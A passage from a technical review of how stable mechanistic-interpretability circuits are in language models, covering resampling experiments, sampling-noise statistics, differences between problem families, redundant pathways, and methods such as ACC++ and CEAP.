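| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | not run |

The published averages for the bootstrap and for new datasets cover all eight rows, while the average for paraphrases covers only the first five. On those five rows, the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, which is worse than its published average, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The mean circuit error is 0.38 for the bootstrap, and nearly the same for new datasets (0.16) and paraphrases (0.15). The published average error for paraphrases is about half that for new datasets mainly because it leaves out the two Llama models on SVA, where the circuits did badly.

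The perfect score for SVA in GPT-2 small also inflates two of the averages. That circuit is a single edge, which the search found every time. Without this row, the bootstrap average drops from 0.56 to 0.50.

### Bootstrap samples and new datasets

The gap between the bootstrap and the new datasets is surprisingly large, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size and kind. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap gave a Jaccard index of 0.39 and a circuit error of 0.66, while new datasets gave 0.86 and 0.15.

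Something other than the random draw probably differed between the two experiments. If the new datasets were larger, they would have averaged away more noise and raised the overlap. A different mix of prompts might account for the lower error. The results for IOI in GPT-2 small also point to a difference in the data or the evaluation. Circuit error and the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's usually move together, but with new datasets the error fell from 0.11 to 0.03 while the divergence rose almost fortyfold.

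Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. That conclusion doesn't follow from their comparison, because every new dataset also adds sampling noise. To show that new prompts disturb a circuit less than resampled ones, a researcher would have to use the same number of prompts, the same templates and the same evaluation data in both tests. It is safer to compare tasks and models under the same kind of resampling.

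### Small circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour

Under the bootstrap, the Llama circuits for IOI gave a different answer from the model on about two thirds of the prompts, and those for SVA on at least three quarters. The error was already this high before any resampling, although Méloux and colleagues take it as a sign that circuits do not generalize well to small variations in the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, a single search on the original data gave errors of 0.69 on IOI and 0.75 on SVA, the same as the bootstrap averages.

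A more likely cause is that the circuits are too small. Even the 20-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains 0.06 percent of the model's edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues generally needed 1 to 2 percent for a faithful circuit. If a mechanism involves hundreds of edges, a search that keeps seven may return a different subset each time. Low overlap between these subsets would be weak evidence that the model has several ways of doing the task.

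Stable selection doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. The SVA circuits in the two Llama models overlapped more than the IOI or Greater-Than circuits (Jaccard indices of 0.66 and 0.69), but they also had the highest errors of all.

The better evidence of instability comes from circuits that mostly work:

- For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits matched the model on 79 percent of the prompts. A Jaccard index of 0.33 means that two of these circuits shared about half their edges.
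- For the same task in the base Llama model, the circuits also matched the model on 79 percent of the prompts and shared about 59 percent of their edges.
- For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits matched the model on 89 percent of the prompts and shared about 80 percent of their edges, or 16 out of 20.

In both Greater-Than cases, the error rate varied little across bootstrap samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Circuits with quite different edges therefore performed about equally well, although they may have failed on different prompts.

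Two rows with similar averages can also differ in how much the overlap varies from pair to pair. For Greater-Than in the base Llama model, most pairs of circuits scored close to the mean of 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For IOI in the same model, the mean was 0.39 and the standard deviation was 0.33, so some pairs had little or nothing in common while others largely matched. In GPT-2 small too, the Jaccard values sometimes fell into separate clusters. Méloux and colleagues consider this consistent with several distinct circuits, but say they cannot rule out borderline edges as the cause.

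### Changed settings and noise

In a plain-language summary on the conference's web page for the study, Méloux and colleagues make the stronger claim that two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions. The results that come closest to supporting this are from an experiment that kept the data fixed and changed the search settings.

They ran seven versions of the search, varying the gradient estimate, the way scores were combined across prompts, and what replaced a patched activation. They then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest Jaccard index was 0.086, between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 that had three edges in common. Circuits of those sizes could have an index of up to 0.36, so the two searches did select mostly different edges. Both circuits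 nevertheless had an error of about 0.20.

A similarly low index can have a harmless explanation. For IOI in the base Llama model, one setting returned 448 edges and another returned 7, with a Jaccard index of 0.016. These figures imply that the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one. The index was low because the two searches stopped at very different circuit sizes.

Almost every setting produced the same single-edge circuit for SVA in GPT-2 small. The exception, a version of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of token embeddings, returned a 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge and had a slightly lower error (0.05, compared with 0.06). If two circuits with no edges in common do equally well, the task and the error measure may not be demanding enough to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

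In the noise experiment above, Méloux and colleagues varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend trying a range of strengths, because a circuit that appears only within a narrow range may be an artifact of the corruption.

### The 0.8 guideline and the study's limits

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8, averaged over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one with a single-edge circuit meets this threshold. Several others reach 0.8 with new datasets or paraphrases, but the guideline is for bootstrap samples.

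The guideline is stricter for small circuits. In a circuit of 7 edges, replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.75, so two circuits of that size meet the guideline only if they are identical. Two edges can change in a circuit of 25, and 11 can change in a circuit of 100. A researcher could therefore pass the test by choosing a larger circuit. It makes sense to fix the size based on faithfulness before testing the overlap.

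Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that all their circuits came from EAP and its variants, that the exact measurements covered only GPT-2 small on two tasks, and that all three tasks follow simple rules, unlike open-ended writing or reasoning. They expect other methods to have similar trouble, because any method that averages scores from a finite sample and then applies a cutoff can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. This is plausible, but they did not test it outside the EAP family.

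They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since more prompts or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

### Repeated training runs in Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar reports higher overlaps, but from an experiment that varied the random seed rather than the prompts. The method, Circuit Condensation, alternates between removing low-scoring edges and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's outputs. A cut is final only if the model still performs well enough on the task and on general text. Senthil Kumar ran the method with three seeds for each of four tasks in eight models.

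The three seeds used the same prompts, starting model and graph. Only the random elements of training changed, and each seed produced a slightly different adapted model. The overlap therefore measures whether repeated training leads to the same edges, not whether a new draw of prompts would. Senthil Kumar describes the result as optimization stability.

| Task | Jaccard index | Containment | Jaccard index relative to chance |
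|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.53 | 0.93 | 205 times |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.68 | 0.89 | 59 times |
| Python docstring completion | 0.76 | 0.94 | 45 times |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pair of words) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 243 times |

The figures are medians over pairs of seeds. Containment is about 0.9 or more for every task, so many of the differences between circuits are in size. The clearest case is IOI in Llama-3.2-3B, where the three circuits ranged from 8 to 267 edges, so the Jaccard index for the smallest and largest can't exceed 0.03. Induction circuits varied much less in size, which helps to explain their higher index.

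The multiples of chance in the last column are a poor way to rank the tasks. Chance overlap is so low for a small circuit that even modest agreement is many times higher. The 7-edge IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B had an index of only 0.39, but that is about 1,000 times chance even if the graph has just the 8,993 edges that Senthil Kumar counts in this model. A large multiple shows that the selection isn't random, but the selection can still be unstable.

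Even a fixed seed did not always give the same circuit. In an earlier version with a coarser graph, Senthil Kumar reran 23 combinations of task and model with the same seed. Most gave the same number of edges, but the IOI circuit in Qwen3-4B grew from 18 to 67 edges at the same accuracy.

### Steering vectors that stay the same

An unstable list of edges matters less if the researcher only needs something computed from the whole list. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) use circuits to steer a model, adding a vector to the residual stream as it generates text to change its behaviour. When they resampled the example prompts with different seeds, the steering vectors and their effect on behaviour stayed the same.

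Saadatinia and colleagues instead build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. They connect two features in successive selected layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar enough. They then keep the 30 connections that are most specific to prompts with the target behaviour, such as toxic text. The steering vector for a layer is the average direction of the selected features in that layer. They don't use patching during the search, so a connection doesn't show that one feature affects the other.

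An average vector can stay about the same when the list changes, but only if few features change or their replacements point in similar directions. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the 30 connections involved 33 features spread over four layers, or about eight per layer. If these features pointed in unrelated directions, replacing two of the eight would lower the cosine similarity between the old and new average vectors from 1 to about 0.75.

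The connections near the cutoff also seem to matter little for steering. In the same experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues reduced a toxicity score by 0.169 with 10 connections, by 0.229 with 30 and by 0.244 with 179. The 149 connections below the usual cutoff added only 0.015, so swapping a few of them with those just above it would probably have little effect. Such swaps could be acceptable for steering the model, but they would undermine a claim that a particular connection is part of the mechanism.

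### Differences between tasks, models and circuit sizes

The task affects stability, but no task is the most stable in every setting. SVA circuits overlapped most in the two Llama models under the bootstrap. With new datasets, IOI circuits overlapped most in the base model. In Circuit Condensation, IOI had the lowest Jaccard index of the four tasks, partly because its circuits varied widely in size. Finding stable circuits for a task in one study therefore doesn't guarantee that circuits for the same task will be stable in another.

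Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Their evidence comes mostly from IOI, where the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models. For SVA, the comparison is between a one-edge circuit and circuits of about 25 edges, and the tables of resampling results have no GPT-2 figures for Greater-Than. With new datasets, the IOI overlap was almost as high in the base Llama model (0.86) as in GPT-2 small (0.88). The models also differ in architecture and training data, so two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

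Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on circuit overlap. On Greater-Than with new datasets, overlap was lower for the instruction-tuned Llama model than for the base model (0.51 versus 0.74), but with paraphrases it was higher (0.85 versus 0.64).

Circuit size complicates all of these comparisons. The SVA circuit was perfectly stable, but it had only one edge. The very large CircuitKIT circuits described earlier also agreed well, partly by chance. The lowest overlaps in the bootstrap study came from circuits of 7 to 21 edges, where a few borderline edges can change the index substantially. The IOI circuits had 20 edges in GPT-2 small and 7 in the Llama models, so circuit size may explain part of the apparent effect of model size.

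## Why circuits change: sampling noise, family differences and redundant pathways

Two searches on the same model can return different circuits because they used too few prompts, because their prompts came from different problem families, or because the model has more than one pathway that can perform the same task. Collecting more prompts of the same kind helps only if the sample was too small, so a researcher needs to know which cause applies.

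### Sampling noise at the cutoff

Suppose that a search keeps every edge whose average score lies above a cutoff c. (Scores here are absolute, so a higher score means a stronger effect.) On an unlimited supply of prompts, a given edge would average μ, and its score varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation s. Its average over n independent prompts then has a standard error of s/√n and, unless n is very small, roughly a normal distribution around μ. The search drops the edge whenever this average happens to fall below c, which has the probability

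P(dropped) = Φ(−(μ − c)√n / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The only thing that matters is how far the edge lies above the cutoff, counted in standard errors.

Suppose an edge's spread equals its mean, and the cutoff is 5 percent below the mean. If two independent searches each drop the edge with probability p, their results disagree on that edge with probability 2p(1 − p).

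| Prompts | Distance to the cutoff in standard errors | Chance that a search drops the edge | Chance that two searches disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | Less than one in a million | Less than one in a million |

A researcher needs about 2.7 × (s/(μ − c))² prompts to reduce the chance of dropping an edge to 5 percent. That is roughly 1,100 prompts for this edge, but 27,000 if the cutoff is only 1 percent below the mean. Two searches disagree half the time about an edge exactly at the cutoff, however many prompts they use. Larger samples help by narrowing the range of scores in which searches are likely to disagree.

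Strong edges reliably stay in the circuit when prompts are resampled, even in small samples. If an edge's mean score is twice the cutoff and its standard deviation equals that mean, then with 100 prompts the mean is five standard errors above the cutoff.

The spread also depends on the scoring method. Méloux and colleagues often measured a spread of about half the mean with exact patching. At that spread, the search would drop the edge in the table in 16 percent of draws of 100 prompts instead of 31 percent. The required number of prompts grows with the square of the spread, so an approximation that doubles the spread needs four times as many prompts for the same reliability.

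Edges near the cutoff can lower the Jaccard index a good deal even when the core of the circuit stays fixed. In the addition example, the circuits from two samples of 200 equations share 80 of their 100 edges, which gives an index of 0.67. This could happen if 60 strong edges appear every time and each search fills the other 40 places more or less at random from 80 edges of nearly equal strength. Two searches would then have 20 of these picks in common on average. If the scores of such edges are spread evenly around the cutoff, the number of unmatched edges falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of equations in the sample. With 800 equations instead of 200, each circuit would have 10 unmatched edges instead of 20, and the index would rise to 0.82.

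Edges that do almost nothing can add to the instability because there are so many of them. The addition model has 9,900 edges outside the circuit. If sampling noise gave each a 0.5 percent chance of scoring above a fixed cutoff, about 50 would enter the circuit in each draw, and most of them would change from one draw to the next.

When a search takes the top 100 edges instead of using a fixed cutoff, the formula is only approximate, because whether an edge is selected also depends on the other edges' scores. Two edges whose scores rise and fall together across prompts can keep their order even if each score varies a lot. Some of the variation does seem to be shared. Wu and colleagues found that on prompts where the model prefers the right answer more strongly, the most important edges score considerably higher and minor edges only slightly higher. This kind of variation widens the gaps between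 scores without changing the order of the edges.

More prompts don't correct a score that is wrong on average. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an example from IOI in GPT-2, where an attention head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, the gradient approximation behind EAP. The approximation underestimates the head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so a search for the top 20 heads misses it. A second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes, moves the head up to 12th and recovers all 20 heads. Without the correction, repeated searches on different samples might well agree with one another and still miss this head every time.

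### Differences between problem families

An edge may also matter more in one problem family than in another. Suppose that one of the addition edges has these average scores, each from 200 prompts:

- bare equations: 0.14
- tables: 0.12
- spelled-out numbers: 0.10
- dialogue: 0.08
- word problems: 0.06

The overall mean score is 0.10, and the cutoff is 0.095, again 5 percent below the mean. Within each family, the score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation s of 0.10.

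If the five families are regarded as a sample of all the forms that an addition problem could take, the overall average is uncertain for two reasons. Other families might have produced a different average, and so might other prompts from the same families. With F families of equal size and n prompts in all,

variance of the average = t²/F + s²/n

where t is the standard deviation of the true family averages. To estimate t, the researcher computes the variance of the five observed averages, which is 0.0010, and subtracts the part that comes from having only 200 prompts per family, which is 0.10²/200 = 0.00005. This leaves 0.00095, so t is about 0.03.

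| Families | Prompts in all | t²/F | s²/n | Chance that a search on new families and prompts drops the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00001 | 36% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.000001 | 36% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.00001 | 25% |

Ten times as many prompts make practically no difference, because they leave t²/F untouched. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 families helps more.

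A bootstrap of the same five families would not reveal the problem, because only s²/n would vary. The search would drop the edge in about 6 percent of draws with 1,000 prompts and almost never with 10,000. The circuit would look more and more stable while remaining just as dependent on the choice of families. (The calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. Researchers rarely choose families at random, and five averages give only a rough estimate of t.)

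An edge that scores 0.50 on dialogue and zero on the other four families also averages 0.10 overall. It enters the circuit when the search covers all five families, but its average drops to zero if the researcher withholds dialogue.

Family differences can be distinguished from sampling noise because the disagreement between circuits follows the family labels. Circuits from two samples of equations match well, while circuits from equations and word problems match poorly, and larger samples don't close this gap. Family differences can also affect strong edges, whereas sampling noise mainly affects edges near the cutoff.

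Wu and colleagues found a clear case of this in GPT-2 small, using a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, since circuits within a group overlapped substantially even though each came from a single prompt.

Overlap between families is harder to interpret without such a comparison. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits found on different variants of the same task. Méloux and colleagues found a similar range across bootstrap samples of a single task, so these values alone could reflect either real differences or noise. For transfer, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* does use the bootstrap to estimate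 how much faithfulness varies by chance. Some circuits lost more faithfulness on another variant than this chance variation would explain.

### Several pathways for the same work

A model may also have two pathways that can each do the job alone. Suppose that routes A and B both carry the second number of an addition problem towards the output, and that the measure of behaviour responds as follows when the researcher patches them:

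| Routes patched | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 |
| A only | 2.9 |
| B only | 2.9 |
| Both | 0.0 |

A method that scores each route separately gives both routes a score of 0.1, because the other route makes up for the loss. If the cutoff is above 0.1, the method drops both routes, and the resulting circuit cannot add.

ACDC avoids this mistake because it tests each edge after removing others. Suppose it removes a route if doing so lowers the measure by less than 0.15 (on the table's scale, for simplicity). If it tests A first, it removes A and must then keep B, because removing both would bring the measure to zero. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well, so which one the researcher reports depends on the order of the tests.

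This also means that a small change in the prompts can have a large effect. If the measured effect of removing A is 0.16 on another sample, ACDC keeps A and removes B. When each route consists of many edges, this one decision changes all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute much of the variation between their circuits to greedy search, which has to choose among edges that the model can individually do without and may choose differently when the input changes slightly. Circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable in their Pythia models, which fits this explanation.

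Redundancy does not always make a circuit unstable. If removing A worsens the metric by close to 0.10 on every sample, ACDC will always remove A and return the same circuit. A larger sample makes this outcome more reliable, but it cannot show that B is the right route and A the wrong one, because either route is sufficient.

Bayat Makou and colleagues review several examples of redundancy in language models. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the IOI circuit. These attention heads contribute more when researchers disable the heads that normally supply the answer. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the same kind of compensation and called it the Hydra effect. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B as it reasons step by step. Several of these pathways write the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text, such as the question,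 the worked examples or the model's own reasoning so far.

A backup head does little in the intact model, so a circuit search may miss it. The search may also underestimate the main head, because the backup reduces the effect of removing it. Parallel pathways, by contrast, are all active in the intact model, and each may receive a modest score near the cutoff.

Joint patching directly tests for redundancy. In the example, patching A or B alone causes a drop of 0.1, but patching both causes a drop of 3.0. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects shows that each route can stand in for the other. The researcher can also exclude route A from the search and check whether it finds another circuit that is equally faithful. If it does, the model has an alternative, but this might be a backup that is hardly active under normal conditions. Measuring its activity in the intact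 model would help determine whether it is.

### Many valid circuits in small networks

Nobody can list all the circuits that reproduce a behaviour in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in it with all other neurons and connections removed, and counted how many always gave the right answer.

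There were 85 such circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so the result did not come from an unlucky choice of data, and more data would not have reduced the list to one.

Méloux and colleagues also tried to interpret each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. On average, 536 assignments fitted each circuit. Even after choosing one of the 85 circuits, a researcher would not have known which algorithm it implements.

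The number of explanations, meaning combinations of a circuit and an interpretation, grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. These are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the network. No network had just one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

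A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues could exhaustively search only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, so the 85 circuits for XOR may not be 85 separate mechanisms. The standard was also fairly lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as having researchers justify by experiment why they left a component out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

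It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models, which have a different architecture and learn far more complicated tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

### Noisy estimates and non-identifiable circuits

Whether a circuit is identifiable, so that unlimited data would single it out, depends on how the researcher defines it.

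Only one set contains the 100 edges with the largest average effect on these addition problems, unless some edges are exactly tied. A small sample may identify the wrong set, but a larger one will come closer. By contrast, many small sets of edges may each reproduce the model's behaviour. The XOR network had 85 such sets, all identified without any sampling error.

Sampling noise and redundant pathways can occur separately. Small samples alone can produce a different set of top 100 edges on every draw, even when the model has only one pathway for the task. It is also possible to find the same 100 edges every time in a model with several equally good pathways.

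A stable ranking supports the claim that certain edges have the largest individual effects. To claim that the model performs the task only through these edges, a researcher also has to look for alternative pathways.

### Agreement as the sample grows

The way to tell sampling noise from family differences is to repeat the search with increasing numbers of prompts and plot the Jaccard index, both for pairs of samples from the same family and for pairs from different families. In the addition example, the result might look like this:

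| Prompts per search | Two samples of equations | Equations and word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 3,200 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

In the equations column, the number of unmatched edges in each circuit falls from 40 to 20, 10 and then 5. It halves each time the number of prompts quadruples, as expected from sampling noise. The other column levels off at about 0.33, which means the two families share only about half their edges however many prompts the researcher uses.

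The samples should not share prompts. As samples drawn from a pool of 1,000 prompts get larger, they share more prompts, and at 1,000 they are identical. The index then rises to 1 whatever the cause of the instability.

Redundant pathways may not show up in a plot of within-family agreement against sample size. As the sample grows, each edge's average score settles at a fixed value, so a method that ranks edges by score will eventually return the same circuit every time, even if the model has other pathways that work just as well. If agreement within a family levels off below 1, the likely reason is either a group of nearly tied edges or randomness in the search, which may lead to a different pathway on each run. Repeating the search on identical prompts shows whether it is random.

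In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measured agreement at different sample sizes in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, much as a language model processes tokens. They used a version of ACDC to find circuits for recognizing classes of object, such as churches or parachutes. In the corrupted images, background replaced the object. For each class, they ran 20 searches at each sample size, using 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images per search. The average Jaccard index rose with each increase in sample size.

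Circuits for the same class still differed, with Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. Of all edges, 34.5 percent appeared in at least 90 percent of the searches for a class, but most edges leading out of attention heads were much less reliable. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement as redundancy in the model. Redundancy may explain part of it, but some was probably sampling noise, because agreement was still improving at 128 images. To separate redundancy from noise, they would need larger samples or a test in which one circuit's edges replace another's.

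*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) provides a related curve for language models. It studies which parameters to train when adapting a model to a new task, so it selects individual parameters rather than edges. It ranks them on a sample of school mathematics problems and selects the top 10,000. The table shows the percentage of these parameters that are also selected using 100 problems, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

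| Problems | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8 | 92.3 | 96.8 |
| 25 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| 50 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 99.1 |

These percentages may overstate stability, because the pattern suggests that the 100 problems include the smaller samples. Averaged over the three models, the share of unmatched parameters falls from 5.4 to 3.2 to 1.7 percent, a ratio of about 3.2 : 1.9 : 1. Sampling noise would produce a ratio of 3 : 1.7 : 1 if the smaller samples were part of the larger one, and 1.9 : 1.3 : 1 if they were separate. If they were part of it, two separate samples of 100 problems would disagree on about 2.4 percent of the parameters.

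That is far better agreement than in most of the edge circuits from the bootstrap study, but the results are only roughly comparable, because a selection of 10,000 parameters is much larger than a circuit of 20 edges and the scores measure different things. Both curves also compare samples of a single kind of input. Agreement improves as the sample grows, but a curve comparing different problem families could still level off well below 1.

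## Whether each problem family yields its own circuit

If two problem families still yield different circuits after thousands of prompts, the model may be processing them differently. A researcher can test this by running the search separately on each family, or even on each prompt, and checking whether similar circuits come from the same family.

Searching family by family gives more reliable scores because the researcher averages over many prompts before selecting edges, but it can only test the families the researcher thought of. In the addition example, five such searches might show that equations and word problems use different edges, but they would not show that the more important division is between sums that carry a digit and sums that don't.

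Finding a separate circuit for each prompt can reveal a division among the prompts that nobody expected. The researcher computes the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, clusters similar circuits, and only then checks which prompts each cluster contains. However, circuits from single prompts are noisy, which lowers the overlap both within and between families.

Clustering algorithms find groups even in random data, so the researcher needs a baseline. Suppose the 1,000 addition prompts have an average Jaccard index of 0.45 within families and 0.20 between them. If the researcher shuffles the family labels, both averages should be about 0.25. If a gap as large as the original almost never appears in thousands of shuffles, the circuits depend on the family.

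### How ACC++ traces one prompt

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) developed ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt, without a corrupted prompt or activation patching. ACC stands for attention-causal communication.

ACC++ explains why an attention head attends to a particular token. At each token, the destination, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, the sources. The weight it gives to source s from destination d is

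weight(d, s) = softmax over all sources of (x_d · Ω x_s / √R)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, and R is the dimension of its query and key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Singular value decomposition splits Ω into R channels (64 in GPT-2 small). Each channel responds to one direction in the residual stream at the destination and another at the source. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can compute what each component contributes through each channel. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal.

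ACC++ ranks the signals with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, and removes them one at a time, strongest first, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.

Suppose a head at the last word of an IOI prompt gives "Mary" a score of 3 and two other tokens scores of 1 and 0. The weight on "Mary" is then 0.84. Removing the strongest signal lowers Mary's score to 0.5 and the weight to 0.31. Removing the next strongest as well lowers the score to -0.5 and the weight to 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, both signals enter the circuit. A signal that raised all three scores equally would not enter, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

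ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that determine where the head attends, then traces those signals to the components that wrote them, and continues back towards the input.

ACC++ edges cover only what makes a head attend to a token, while EAP edges also cover what the head then copies from it. ACC++ also recalculates only that head's attention after removing each signal, so it does not directly measure how much the signal matters for the final answer. An ACC++ circuit and an EAP circuit for the same prompt could differ for these reasons alone.

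### Name order and wording in IOI

Franco and colleagues combined 15 wordings of the IOI task with both orders of the two names and generated 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly.

The labels ABBA and BABA give the order of the names, where A is the right answer and B is the person named twice. "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" is an ABBA prompt, because the answer, Justin, comes first. "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" is a BABA prompt.

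In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each name order. Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each group, the one with the smallest average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) to the others. Both representatives contain head 9 in layer 9, which copies the chosen name to the output. But the signals that direct this head in the two circuits point in partly opposite directions at the destination token (their cosine similarity is negative) and are nearly unrelated at the source token.

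Franco and colleagues had a language model read text in which each signal was strong and then describe the signal. According to these descriptions, GPT-2 small recognizes "Kelly" in the BABA prompt as the second item in a parallel pair. Four heads write this feature at "Kelly", and head 6 in layer 8 writes a matching feature at the final "to", so that head 9 in layer 9 attends to "Kelly". This method would fail in the ABBA prompt because "Justin" comes first, and there the same two heads rely on more general features related to sentence structure and repetition.

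Other parts of the circuit hardly changed. Head 9 in layer 5 received almost the same signals in both representatives. Head 2 in layer 3 appears to serve the same function for BABA as head 7 in layer 4 does for ABBA, since their destination signals closely matched.

The verbal descriptions are less certain than the grouping, which does not depend on them. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a second language model matched its description to text where the signal was strong significantly more often than to random text. By this standard, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The account of the two name orders is also based on one representative prompt for each. A stronger test would be to remove the "second item" signal and see whether the model fails on BABA prompts but not on ABBA prompts.

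How distinct the groups look also depends on how finely the researcher describes a circuit. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, 10,296 possible edges by Franco and colleagues' count, and 658,944 possible edge-channel combinations. The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues compared these combinations, and less distinct when they compared only components or edges. Some of the difference between ABBA and BABA therefore lies in what the same heads communicate, and a researcher who lists only the heads might reasonably conclude that the two name orders share much of a circuit.

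### Pythia and Gemma

Pythia-160M is similar to GPT-2 small in size and architecture, but its circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Researchers therefore can't assume that the families found in one model apply to another.

The differences between Pythia's groups can be small. Franco and colleagues compared a wording in which the two people were "working at" a place with one in which they were "commuting to" it, and found very similar representative circuits. In both, head 5 in layer 4 responded to the repeated name. The "commuting to" wording also contains the word "to" twice, and the same head responded to that repetition, apparently marking the "to" that introduces the recipient. The two circuits are distinguishable, but the difference looks more like an extra step in the same procedure than a separate procedure.

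Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. Its circuits tended to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings, and circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than the ones they varied. Noise in the traces could also produce similar results.

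An experiment with 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese makes it less likely that noise is the whole explanation. Gemma's circuits grouped by language, even though most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages. ACC++ can therefore detect families in this model when the prompts differ enough.

### Two groups of agreement prompts

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CEAP, a method closer to EAP-IG. They scored every edge separately on each of 1,000 prompts for a task, written in various templates. They then chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error was below 0.2 and compared the circuits of that size.

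The clearest case is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, described earlier, where the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no edges. The same two groups appeared when Wu and colleagues compared the complete rankings of edges, so the split did not result from where they cut off the circuit. They report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

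The agreement prompts came in many templates but formed only two groups, so most templates must have shared much of their circuit with others. This supports the view that circuits differ between families, but not that every template has its own circuit.

### Sparse training as a remedy

A model with less capacity might have to use one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that Gao and colleagues (2025) had trained to have few nonzero weights, which makes their circuits smaller. The models were built for code, so the test used two coding tasks, one on single and double quotation marks and one on the Python keywords "else" and "elif".

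The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose considerably as the models became sparser, but overlap between the two tasks also rose. For the quotation-mark task, overlap between templates increased about as much as overlap between tasks. If sparsity had merged the circuits for one task, overlap between its templates should have risen much more than overlap between unrelated tasks.

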